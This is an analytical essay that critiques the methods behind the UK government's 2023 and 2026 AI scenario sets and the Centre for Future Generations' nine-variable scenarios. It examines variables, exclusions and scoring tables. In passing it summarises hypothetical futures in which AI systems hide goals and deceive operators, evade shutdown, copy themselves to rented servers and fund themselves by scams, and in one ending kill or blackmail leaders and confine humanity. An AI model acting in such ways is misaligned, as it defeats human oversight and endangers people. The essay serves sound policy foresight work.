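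For each variable, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems only answer requests and cannot improve themselves. At the high end, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and acts in the physical world. Access ranges from control by a few large technology companies to a market of start-ups and open-source developers. The office conceded that two extremes per variable were unrealistic, but it needed to limit the number of combinations.

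Five variables with two states each give 2⁵ = 32 configurations. The experts tested every extreme against every other and eliminated the combinations they found implausible or incoherent, which left 13 configurations. They then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. While writing these up, the office restored some of the detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every variable.

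| Variable | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. The large companies catch up within a few weeks, but by then criminals and terrorists also have the tools, and the public is nervous and makes little use of the technology. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, employers automate jobs with capable but narrow systems controlled by technology companies. In the "Wild West", many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools made for crime multiply. In Advanced AI on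 a Knife's Edge, the world quickly comes to depend on very general systems, one of which may be impossible to test across all its uses. In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than expected and investors look elsewhere.

The scores make it harder to match the scenarios to the 32 original configurations. Four of the 25 scores are 3, a middle value that was not used in the elimination. The "Wild West" scenario has a 3 for both capability and use, so it could have come from any of four configurations.

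### Nineteen eliminations without reasons

The consistency check removed 19 configurations, and the vote removed another eight. The office doesn't name any of them or list the pairs of states that the experts rejected. Five two-state variables form only 40 pairs, so all the judgements would have fitted on one page. The experts also used a technique called impact mapping, but the glossary of the 2026 edition defines this as a way to choose a product's features, which doesn't help readers follow the reasoning.

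The Government Office for Science publishes the pairs that experts considered "most strongly coherent", with a short reason for each. There are 14 pairs after removing duplicates.

| Pair | Reason |
|---|---|
| Low capability, open access | open-source developers catch up when breakthroughs stop |
| Low capability, low safety | misuse can still grow, and many weaker systems are hard to regulate |
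| High capability, controlled access | large companies drive progress and decide who gets the results |
| High capability, low safety | regulation lags behind fast progress |
| High capability, low cooperation | powerful systems could start an arms race |
| Controlled access, high use | large companies are better at winning mass adoption |
| Controlled access, high cooperation | uncontrolled access makes cooperation difficult |
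| Open access, low safety | open systems are easier to misuse and harder to monitor |
| Open access, low use | misuse could turn the public against AI |
| High safety, high use | people and businesses prefer systems they consider safe |
| High safety, high cooperation | safety is more likely if countries agree on procedures |
| Low safety, low use | people distrust systems with safety problems |
| Low safety, low cooperation | both existed in 2023 and may be connected |
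| High use, high cooperation | cooperation limits misuse and builds trust |

These are mostly statements about causes and tendencies, which a consistency check doesn't consider. A tendency in one direction doesn't make the opposite impossible. For example, the experts associated low capability with open access, but AI Disappoints combines low capability with controlled access. They also associated low safety with both low and high capability. Readers therefore can't identify the excluded combinations by reversing the listed relationships.

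Any pair that appears in the finished scenarios must have passed the check. If scores of 1 and 2 count as the low end of a variable and 4 and 5 as the high end, the five scenarios contain 24 of the 40 pairs. The experts' list indicates that another five were acceptable, which leaves 11 that the experts might have rejected.

They need not have rejected many. Suppose they ruled out these four:

- high cooperation with high capability
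- high cooperation with open access
- high use with open access
- high use with low safety

Each excluded combination goes against a tendency in the table. A world with high use must have controlled access and high safety, and its capability and cooperation cannot both be high, which leaves three configurations. In a world with low use, safety can be high or low. If cooperation is low, all four mixes of capability and access are possible, but if it is high, only low capability with controlled access is possible. That gives 2 × (4 + 1) = 10 configurations, for a total of 13. All five published scenarios can be among them.

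This is only one possible reconstruction, since other exclusions would also leave 13. But it shows that excluding four of the 40 pairs could account for the whole reduction, and no fewer could. Someone who disagreed with one of the real exclusions would want to know which futures it had removed. The Norwegian defence planners whom Johansen describes made a similarly drastic cut but gave their reasons.

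The office explains that it left new British government policies out of the final set so that officials could test their own ideas against the scenarios. It also left out largely favourable futures, because most of its experts thought the world would not reach one without government action.

This second rule removed a future that the experts' list supports. A configuration of five variables contains ten pairs, and the number of those pairs on the list roughly measures how well the configuration fits together. Three configurations share the highest count, which is six. One is Unpredictable Advanced AI, and another differs from it only in having low capability. In the third, a few companies control powerful AI that is safe, widely used and subject to international cooperation. No scenario in the 2023 set resembles this third one, and none scores above 3 for cooperation. Officials could use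 the set to look for policies that prevent harm, but not to ask what problems would remain if things went well.

### Published 15 months later

The 2023 scenarios were already dated when they were published in full on 28 April 2025. Each narrative listed turning points in 2025 that would lead to its future, and nearly a third of that year had passed. The evidence on use included three months of falling visits to ChatGPT's website in mid-2023, but by mid-2024 ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users, according to the Government Office for Science's second edition. The 2023 text discussed open models such as Llama 2 and Falcon but was written too early to cover DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model of January 2025 ended what the office now calls America's uncontested leadership.

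The Government Office for Science had warned that it built the scenarios quickly for the summit, might have missed evidence, and expected parts to become outdated soon. Departments still used them widely. The delay harmed the descriptions of the five variables' states more than the variables themselves, which the office later reviewed and mostly kept. A policy team that adopted the full report on publication had less than 14 months before the second edition replaced it. The second edition was more up to date when published, citing capability measurements from as late as February 2026, four months earlier.

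### Six variables and a higher floor

For the rebuild, the office worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The office rewrote all the evidence and concluded that the old variables still captured the main uncertainties, but it made three changes after peer review.

The most important change was to separate labour displacement from adoption, the new name for the level of use. Two countries could use AI equally widely, even if it made most workers more productive in one and replaced them in the other, and the earlier five variables did not score that difference separately. The office also moved constraints on computing power and data from access to capability. The 2023 definition of controlled access included scarce chips and expensive training, so a shortage that held back the leading companies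 themselves did not clearly fit under any variable. The third change was to rename variables, for example from "safety" to "security".

The Government Office for Science also moved misuse of AI from the variable for use to the one for security, a fourth change that it doesn't list but that affects the scores. The security score therefore combines whether AI systems do what their operators want with whether some operators want to do harm. Systems could do exactly what their operators want and still help criminals on a huge scale. Transformation Economy, one of the new scenarios, scores 4 for security because its systems generally behave as intended, even though serious malicious use continues. This makes the security score ambiguous in a way similar to the ambiguity the office had just removed from adoption.

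Every variable now has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the limits of what seemed plausible in 2026 for 2030. Comparing the low ends shows how far the office moved them.

| Variable | Low end in 2023 | Low end in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, under human oversight | AI automates many digital tasks and supports scientific discoveries, but struggles with long, open-ended work |
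| Access | large technology companies own most systems, and chips and data are scarce | a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, with open-weight models far behind |
| Safety or security | safety work lags behind AI development, and some systems are biased or poorly tested | AI often evades human control, with severe and widespread malfunctions and misuse |
| Use or adoption | AI plays a smaller part in daily life, and businesses develop few attractive products | people and businesses use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with limited autonomy |
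| Cooperation | countries withhold resources and regulate in different ways, amid more conflict | rivalry over powerful and military AI causes conflict and fragmentation |

The 2026 scenarios had to raise the lowest level of the capability scale. Companies were already selling agents that plan and complete long tasks, so AI that merely answers requests was no longer a possible future. The original scale was meant to last until 2030, but its low end was out of date in less than three years. The 2026 scenarios also lowered the top of the cooperation scale. In 2023, a 5 meant that countries shared resources and aligned their regulations in a calmer world, whereas in 2026 it means that they agree on some common standards while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue.

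Moving the ends of the scale keeps the scenarios useful, because officials don't need to plan for conditions that no longer exist. But readers who see only the charts may now take a 1 for capability to mean weak AI. In the Open Frontier scenario, which has that score, AI writes nearly all computer code and runs cyberattacks that last for weeks, and some rogue systems have accumulated resources and avoided being shut down.

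Capability scores of 1, 3 and 5 correspond to three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The Government Office for Science defines these relative to "current trends" but sets no measurable threshold between them. One trend it cites is the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, as estimated by the research organisation METR. Length here means how long the task takes a person. The office reports that this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. An annex cites an older estimate that it doubled every seven months.

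At the slower, seven-month rate, AI would reach tasks of one working month by the spring of 2028, and at the faster rate by early 2027. Yet the office uses tasks of a month or longer to describe continued progress in 2030. In the slow trajectory, AI manages tasks in fields such as software that would take a person days. But progress in that trajectory slows only after 2028, and even the seven-month rate would bring AI to tasks of nearly three working weeks by the start of that year.

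The office has good reasons not to extrapolate METR's figures directly. The figures cover structured tasks with results that are easy to check, and they are based on a 50% success rate, which would be too low for an employee. The office based its trajectories on several kinds of evidence and on expert judgement. However, the trajectories give officials no number they could check in 2028 to see which one the world was following.

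The definition of low capability now also includes a cause, constraints that slow progress. In Slow Burn, these are shortages of computing power and specialised data and the limits of current designs. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Neither scenario has companies or foreign governments deliberately slowing development, although the scenarios had to leave out only British policy.

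### Old and new scenarios side by side

Annex C of the 2026 edition matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor. In the table below, arrows point from old scores to new ones. The new scores come from the scenario narratives.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Use or adoption | Cooperation | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
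| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the slow trajectory but differ in who has the technology. In Slow Burn, the market for AI companies corrects in 2028, businesses give AI little autonomy, and the technology spreads about as slowly as electricity did in the early 20th century. In Open Frontier, businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models because computing power is scarce, and Chinese systems become the standard outside the United States and Europe. Adoption resembles that of the internet, and attackers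 generally outpace defenders.

In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards. Humans still supervise most tasks, about half of businesses use AI, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, open-weight models are about 18 months behind, and employers automate whole jobs from 2029. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and lower consumer spending cancels almost all of the expected growth.

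In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task from 2029 because it has automated its own research and development. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets models about six months behind them. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and deceives its operators, who dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing an arms race with China.

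The annex explains some of the changes well. The office dropped the name AI Disappoints because it no longer expected AI to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. It raised the use score for Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because mass displacement requires many firms to adopt AI. It also cut the safety score of the former Knife's Edge scenario from 4 to 1 to match the scenario's themes. The old score was odd, since the summary already described a system that might be impossible to evaluate, and it would have led anyone using the 2023 scores to find a future with powerful and fairly safe AI to choose this scenario.

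The annex gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, but the narrative gives it as 3. The annex also doesn't mention four of the changes in the table: capability and security in Transformation Economy, and access and adoption in Take-Off.

Some of the comparisons also make little sense because the scales have changed. The capability score fell from 4 in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" to 3 in "Transformation Economy", although the old scenario had narrow systems and the new one has AI that can do most remote jobs. The annex still treats old and new scores as if they were on the same scale.

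### An inherited structure

The Government Office for Science writes that the new scenarios use the same method as the old ones, but its method chapter reports the reduction from 32 configurations to 13 and then to five only for 2023. Adding a sixth variable doubles the number of combinations of extremes to 64 and raises the number of pairs from 40 to 60. For 2026, the chapter describes desk research, workshops and peer review, with the revised variables as a framework, but it includes no count of surviving configurations, no new shortlist and no second vote. As far as the published account shows, the office kept the structure of the 2023 set and did not repeat the elimination.

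The definitions behind the old judgements had changed. Access no longer included constraints, security now included misuse, and the extremes of every variable had moved. If the old judgements had still applied, adding high or low labour displacement to each of the 13 surviving combinations would have given 26 candidates, and the experts would have needed to judge only the 20 new pairs.

The new scenarios contain three pairs that were neither in the 2023 scenarios nor on the experts' list of coherent pairs. Open Frontier combines low capability with low cooperation. Take-Off combines low security with high adoption and with restricted access. The experts may have accepted all three pairs in 2023 but not voted for the configurations that contained them. Or they may have rejected one, in which case the office changed its mind without telling readers.

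Take-Off combines low security with high adoption, a pair that looks wrong at first but is possible because the system hides its goals and competition leads governments and companies to use it anyway. In 2023 the experts thought that people would avoid unsafe AI, which is plausible if they know about the danger. The office answers this objection well, but readers have to find the answer in the story because there is no table of judgements.

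The relationships between variables listed in the second edition are again tendencies, and many now come with a qualification in the opposite direction. For instance, higher capability could drive an arms race or persuade countries to cooperate. The statement that significant labour displacement requires higher adoption comes closest to ruling out a combination, but the office adds that uneven adoption could displace many workers. These qualifications are sensible, but they would make it hard to eliminate many of the 64 configurations.

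At one minute per pair, a group could have checked every pair of scores in a little over six hours. Six variables with five possible scores each have 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations but only 15 × 25 = 375 pairs. A full check would also have tested the intermediate scores that the scenarios use.

### Powerful AI that few people use

One limitation the Government Office for Science lists for its new scenarios is their assumption that higher capability generally leads to higher adoption. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since people trust more reliable AI more and can use it for more things. The scenarios contain few exceptions to it. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in all three futures where capability is at least 3, and no more than 3 in the two where capability is 1.

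The office acknowledges that AI could be powerful but little used if access were heavily restricted, or if legal, organisational or cultural barriers held people back. It adds that this might also mean less labour displacement. None of the five scenarios explores this future, so officials who want to prepare for it have to build their own scenario.

The 2023 set included one scenario in which AI was powerful but little used. Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, and the experts' list of coherent pairs did not link those two variables in either direction. The office merged this scenario into Take-Off because both dealt with AI that pursues the wrong goals. The merged version scores 4 for use, so the only example of that combination was lost.

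The office's evidence suggests that this combination deserves attention. Only about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and less than a third of employees in those firms did. Research by Anthropic, an AI company, found that actual use was a fraction of what AI could already do. The office says its high-adoption futures require investment in computing power to keep accelerating, AI to become much cheaper than human labour, organisations to change how they work, and Britain to retain access to foreign models. They also require that no public backlash or new regulation stops adoption. Any of these conditions could fail while AI continued to improve.

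If they did fail, Britain would face different problems from those in Transformation Economy or Take-Off. Most people might keep their jobs, but firms could lose customers to foreign competitors that used AI better. Hostile states and criminals would have powerful tools even if British hospitals and ministries did not. Policy priorities would shift from retraining displaced workers towards getting access to AI or adapting organisations to it.

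The merger also removed a second combination, high capability with open access, which Unpredictable Advanced AI was the only scenario in either edition to include. In the 2026 set, access scores no higher than 3 once capability reaches 3, and open-weight models reach the frontier only when progress slows. Yet the Government Office for Science estimates that an open-weight model matches a closed one after about three months, and observes that this gap has shortened despite rapid progress. A future in which anyone can download very powerful AI seems at least as important to a security ministry as one in which two companies monopolise it.

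The 2023 set also had two scenarios at the top of the capability scale, with opposite scores for access, safety and use. The new set has only one, Take-Off, which combines the fastest progress with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Officials can compare two ways for AI progress to slow and two ways for it to continue, but they can't compare Take-Off with a version in which, say, the leading powers cooperate. Any set of five scenarios would have left gaps, and the office used one of the five places for Augmented Growth, which corrected the earlier lack of favourable futures.

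The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the new set for its own planning, and its case shows how these gaps affect users. It assumed advanced AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would deploy and govern it. It therefore chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The department treated the depth of adoption as one of its main uncertainties, but the three scenarios score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption, so its starting set had no future in which powerful AI exists and the health service barely uses it.

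## The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios from nine yes-or-no variables

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that helps policymakers prepare for new technologies, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no variables, which give 512 possible combinations. The British government's first set of scenarios had five variables and 32 combinations. The centre also published much that the British account leaves out, including a threshold for every variable and the combinations it ruled out, so readers can retrace most of the work and see where it goes wrong.

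The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the finished narratives appeared that July in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The team chose morphological analysis because it wanted more than two axes. The Norwegian defence study had shown how to do this, and the British scenarios, which came out during the project, confirmed the choice. The centre calls its approach pragmatic and does not claim that others could reuse it unchanged.

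### From 25 candidates to nine

The centre began with 25 candidate variables that passed a test of decision relevance, meaning that a change in the variable could alter a major decision, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. It then cut the list to nine by testing for causal independence. The centre dropped a factor as "upstream" if it mattered mainly through its influence on other variables, and as "downstream" if it mainly followed from them.

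Each of the nine core variables is a statement that is either true or false.

| Variable | True if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined desk tasks of more than five steps, and roughly match humans on tests of agency |
| Automated research | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
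| Guardrails | safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools prevent misuse that would kill over a million people, cause over $100 billion in damage or shift election results by over 3% |
| Scalable alignment | a known method reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
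| Clear front-runner | one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China rivalry | both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to win a decisive strategic advantage |
| Multilateral agreement | at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict AI models above some threshold |

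The centre estimates that the largest training run of 2024 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps), a little less than half the threshold for open-weight models.

These definitions are far more exact than the British ones, and anyone can check most of them against later events. The ones for guardrails and scalable alignment are harder to check. People would notice if guardrails failed, but a year without failures could mean either that they worked or that nobody tried hard to get past them. Scalable alignment has to work where humans can no longer judge what an AI system does, so humans would also struggle to confirm that it works.

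The centre lists 13 discarded variables. Together with the nine core variables that makes 22, so three of the stated 25 are missing.

| Discarded variable | True if | Main reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| *Upstream* | | |
| Public backlash | over 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress | makes an agreement more likely |
| Perceived consciousness | at least half of Americans think AI is conscious | mostly affects an agreement |
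| Data wall breached | developers have five times as much good training text | helps them reach automated research |
| Economic crisis | an outside shock causes a global recession | reduces funding |
| Chip supply | supply no longer limits the number of AI chips | speeds up scaling |
| Safety limit crossed | a leading company passes its own safety threshold without the required protections | may affect developers and an agreement |
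| 2024 US election | (the outcome) | affects export controls, open-weight models and rivalry |
| Information security | companies can stop non-state actors from stealing their models and secrets | affects open-weight models and China's position |
| Taiwan | a Chinese invasion, blockade or quarantine cuts off AI chips | slows scaling and makes an arms race more likely |
| Sudden take-off | a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence within a month | makes misalignment more likely |
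| *Downstream* | | |
| Quick uptake | over a billion people use AI every week | depends on capability, alignment and competition |
| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least five percentage points | depends on how autonomous AI is |
| Strategic advantage | AI can undermine nuclear deterrence | would probably follow from superintelligence |

According to the Centre for Future Generations, the core variables also influence each other. Weak guardrails could lead to an arms race or a treaty, a large American lead could prevent an arms race, and an arms race could lead developers to neglect safety. A clear front-runner would have more time to work on alignment. Open-weight models would make misuse more likely and a decisive lead harder to keep. The centre adds in its background paper that open-weight developers are less likely to stay near the frontier when progress is fast.

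The sorting looks somewhat arbitrary. The centre dropped information security because it mostly affects open-weight models and China's position, but kept the size of the American lead, which it considers important largely because it affects an arms race.

Causal independence is also an odd requirement for this method. Johansen asks only for independent definitions. If the nine variables had no influence on one another, the team could exclude only combinations that are contradictory by definition. The test makes more sense as a way to avoid counting nearly the same thing twice, but then the choice of which variables to cut should depend on whether a variable can differ while the others stay the same. Job loss can, which is why the Government Office for Science gave it a separate variable in 2026. Uptake can too, and without it the nine variables cannot describe powerful AI that few people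 use.

### Four exclusions and 210 configurations

The team then looked for pairs and triples of states that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. The centre reports excluding three of the 144 pairs and one of the 672 triples.

| Excluded combination, as printed | Reason | Configurations that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| no automated research, no scalable alignment | alignment matters less if AI is less capable | 128 |
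| clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | all three cannot be true while companies lead development | 64 |
| powerful open-weight models, insufficient guardrails | futures with misuse matter more for policy | 128 |
| US–China rivalry, no automated research | governments would not make AI a security priority without rapid gains from automated research | 128 |

The exclusions overlap, but grouping the variables that share an exclusion gives the exact total. No exclusion involves useful agents, so both states of that variable remain. Three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails remain, as do seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have five remaining combinations out of eight, four with automated research and one without it.

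surviving configurations = 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210

The four exclusions leave 210 configurations, or 41 percent of the field. A strict consistency check would have left 336, because only the second and fourth exclusions are based on the claim that certain states cannot occur together. The other two remove a further 126 configurations because the centre thought them less useful.

The centre meant the first exclusion to set alignment aside in futures where AI stays fairly weak, but it did this by removing every configuration in which research is not automated and alignment is unsolved. As a result, in all 42 remaining configurations without automated research, someone has found a method for aligning AI systems too advanced for humans to judge. This doesn't fit the centre's own story of stalled progress, in which companies cannot even stop agents from tricking the software that grades them. Marking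 alignment as "not applicable" in those 42 cases would have given the same total without the false claim that alignment is solved.

The fourth exclusion is plausible as a rule of thumb, but the centre's arms-race narrative violates it for about a year. The United States and China launch their state projects in 2026, after an American model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. AI agents don't greatly accelerate research until late 2027. The final situation follows the rule, but by then governments in the story have already made AI a security priority because of its value for hacking.

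In 84 of the 210 configurations, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably complete six-step office tasks. The team might also have excluded this pair of answers, since the definition requires a threefold speed-up of the entire research process, which includes a great deal of planning and coordination. A few of these configurations could be defensible, because a system might write excellent code and still fail to navigate a website. Excluding all 84 would have left 126 configurations.

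### Harmless open models and a Chinese lead

As printed, the third exclusion contradicts the explanation beside it. The centre says it left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. But the printed exclusion lists powerful open-weight models and *insufficient* guardrails, which is closer to the future the centre wanted to keep.

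The mistake doesn't change the total. Both versions keep the 140 configurations without powerful open-weight models and add 70 with them, though not the same 70. The published scenarios follow the explanation, since two of them show criminals or terrorists using open-weight models after someone has removed the safeguards. The printed states are probably an error, and anyone who used them to compute the configurations would exclude those two scenarios.

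Correcting the slip would solve only part of the problem, because the guardrails variable covers closed models and biological design tools. A company could protect its closed model perfectly while hackers misused an open-weight one. None of the nine variables records whether large-scale misuse happens, so no combination of their states can represent what the centre meant.

Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative grounds for exclusion. Relevance is a fourth, and the centre deserves credit for stating it openly. A policymaker with limited time may well learn more from a future in which open models cause harm. But the choice also limits what readers can learn from the set. European governments that rely on open-weight models would want to know what a good outcome requires, and would need a successful case to compare with the failures. The closest example in the set is an ending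 in which slightly weaker European open models give users an alternative to American companies.

The same caution applies to the study's main public message. The Centre for Future Generations' press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, reports significant change in every scenario examined. A team that selects scenarios for their importance to policymakers will naturally find important changes in all of them. Evidence from outside the scenarios supports the message better. The Centre's *The closing window for AI governance* cites companies that already hire fewer people because of AI and creative workers striking over its use. Such evidence makes a future without disruption unlikely, but not impossible.

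In the exclusion about the front-runner, by contrast, the states are sensible but the explanation is wrong. The centre defines the American lead as narrow if it is *less* than a year. An American company that is at least a year ahead of all competitors is also at least a year ahead of China, so the lead cannot be narrow. But the explanation describes the same variable as an American lead of *at least* a year. On that reading, the exclusion would remove every future in which one American company is far ahead and there is no treaty, which is among the most obvious futures to consider.

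The original definition also explains why the exclusion does not apply when there is an agreement. A multilateral consortium counts as a developer, and if one took the lead, the best American and Chinese companies could both trail it while staying close to each other. The remaining case is a Chinese lead, where it is unclear from the definitions whether a trailing American developer counts as "less than a year ahead". If it does, the exclusion rules out a Chinese lead of a year or more without an agreement, a possibility the centre never discusses.

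### Ten endings

The four exclusions still left too many futures to write up, so the team grouped them by judgement. It looked for "must-have" situations and asked whether changing the other variables would alter what policymakers should do. One such situation was escalating US–China rivalry with automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Twelve of the 210 configurations fit this situation. They differ in useful agents, alignment, and the mix of open-weight models and guardrails. The team folded such variations into other scenarios if they did not change the main story.

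This step produced ten initial narratives, which became five scenarios with two endings each. The centre says it had no fixed number in mind, but also that it wanted no more than ten. It did not assign probabilities, because it wanted readers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it.

Each scenario starts in mid-2025 and proceeds year by year until an event splits it into two endings. The full stories are in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*.

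In Plateau, good training data runs short and investors lose patience. In 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, completes one last enormous training run. If the resulting agent disappoints, the ending is A Bright Winter, in which AI shares crash but modest, cheap tools spread slowly enough for people to adapt. If the agent works, the result is Decentralised Mayhem. A rival releases an equally good open-weight model four months later, outsiders break its safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms small firms and local governments.

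In Big AI, five American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision, while China falls more than a year behind because it has too few chips. The endings diverge in 2027, when the United States restricts open-weight models. In The Agent Economy, Europe responds by building competitive models of its own. In Silicon Blackmail, the US restrictions also stop cloud providers anywhere from hosting large open-weight training runs, and Europe becomes dependent on companies that then threaten to leave.

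In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft. This accident later leads the United States and China to agree not to let companies release more capable models. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems and then solve alignment, and dozens of countries sign a licensing treaty. In Unstable Pause, new designs make the systems' reasoning unreadable, and both powers start using advanced models again in 2031.

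In Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments both run secret projects, and China steals American models. In July 2028 the United States rejects a pause because neither side could verify it. In Hot War, China then invades Taiwan. In Multipolar World, it blockades the island instead, a nuclear standoff ends in a shaky truce, and Europe emerges as a third power.

In Take-off, AI systems automate their own development, and China and the United States both release powerful open-weight models. Terrorists use one to create a virus, which the authorities barely contain. By 2030 AI runs entire organisations. In The Cognitive Revolution, the systems remain mostly benevolent and humanity slows down to decide what it wants. In Loss of Control, most of the systems have been hiding their own goals. In 2032 they kill or blackmail political leaders, then build a joint successor that confines people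 to a few comfortable reserves.

The centre doesn't label these endings with their nine states, but the narratives settle many of them.

| Ending | Automated research | Scalable alignment | Narrow US lead | Powerful open-weight models | US–China rivalry | Multilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Bright Winter | no | unclear | yes | unclear | no | no |
| Decentralised Mayhem | no | unclear | yes | yes | no | no |
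| The Agent Economy | no | unclear | no | unclear | no | no |
| Silicon Blackmail | no | unclear | no | no | no | no |
| Licensed Utopia | yes | yes | unclear | no | no | yes |
| Unstable Pause | yes | no | unclear | no | unclear | no |
| Hot War | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Multipolar World | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The Cognitive Revolution | yes | unclear | yes | yes | yes | no |
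| Loss of Control | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The endings of Arms Race form the most dramatic fork in the set, but they are identical in this table because none of the nine variables records whether there is a war. The truce in Multipolar World doesn't count as a multilateral agreement, since it binds only a few powers.

Take-off is also unusual because its endings depend on the AI systems' actual goals. In the other four scenarios, the ending depends on an event that people could see and react to. In Loss of Control, most safety researchers believe alignment is solved until the killings begin, so an official tracking the nine variables would have recorded the wrong state for alignment.

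The narratives also use the discarded upstream variables as causes. The data wall and an economic downturn stop progress in Plateau, and stolen models and Taiwan drive Arms Race. In Diplomacy, a company passes its own safety limit and asks governments for a ban. This is a sensible use for the variables, but it means the systematic search never covered the choice of cause. Progress might also stall because of regulation, or because chips ran out while data was plentiful, and each cause would give policymakers a different problem.

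### What two axes leave out

The Centre for Future Generations simplifies its framework for readers to "two key variables": whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Özcan and colleagues place the five scenarios on these axes but concede that they have not defined the axes precisely. In *Advanced AI Futures*, Wolf (2025) briefly summarises the study and describes its framework using only these two variables.

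The first axis largely matches the variable for automated research. The second combines those for the front-runner, the American lead and open-weight models. Neither axis accounts for the difference between Diplomacy and Arms Race. Both scenarios have fast progress, and the centre gives them the same growth rate for the largest training runs, 3.25 times a year before a gradual slowdown. They differ in how governments respond, which the centre covers with its variables for rivalry and agreement. Alignment separates the endings of Diplomacy and probably those of Take-off, and a powerful open-weight model causes the damage in Decentralised Mayhem. These four variables account for most of the distinctions that a two-by-two matrix could not have made.

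The other variables added less to the scenarios. Only A Bright Winter lacks useful agents, and the narratives rarely distinguish between guardrails in closed models and misuse of open ones. Whether a front-runner is a year ahead of everyone else is one of the nine core variables, but the answer appears to be no in all ten endings, even though a "single dominant actor" is supposed to mark one end of the second axis. Big AI comes closest, with five companies that quietly divide the market.

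The published growth rates also show that a set of scenarios can pass a check of its variables' states and still be inconsistent. Take-off assumes that training compute, the number of operations used in training, grows more than fivefold each year, and that leading models have used over 10²⁹ operations by 2028. The centre's numerical projections for this scenario use an initial growth rate of 3.5 times a year. Even without any slowdown, that would raise the 2024 figure only to about 6.9 × 10²⁸ by 2028. The centre presents its numbers as rough guides for comparing scenarios, which is a fair defence of a small gap, but the two rates leave it unclear how fast compute grows in Take-off.

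### Eight months of revision

The Centre for Future Generations used elements of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. It invited people from universities, civil society and government. To avoid commercial influence, it excluded anyone with direct industry ties. The centre counts 20 experts but names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. The group included specialists in AI forecasting, Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological risks.

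The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in structured sessions that November. Some who had been unavailable commented between January and April 2025. The experts could point out implausible stories or missing futures, but the centre's staff had made the exclusions, and the published account does not mention asking the experts to judge the pairs one by one. Reviewers reading a finished story can easily miss a future that an earlier exclusion removed.

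The team had assumed that an arms race backed by governments would lead to open conflict. In their feedback, some experts said that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. Together, the two are more useful to a defence ministry than either one alone. The change also shows how much the final set depended on discussion, because recombining the nine variables would not have suggested it.

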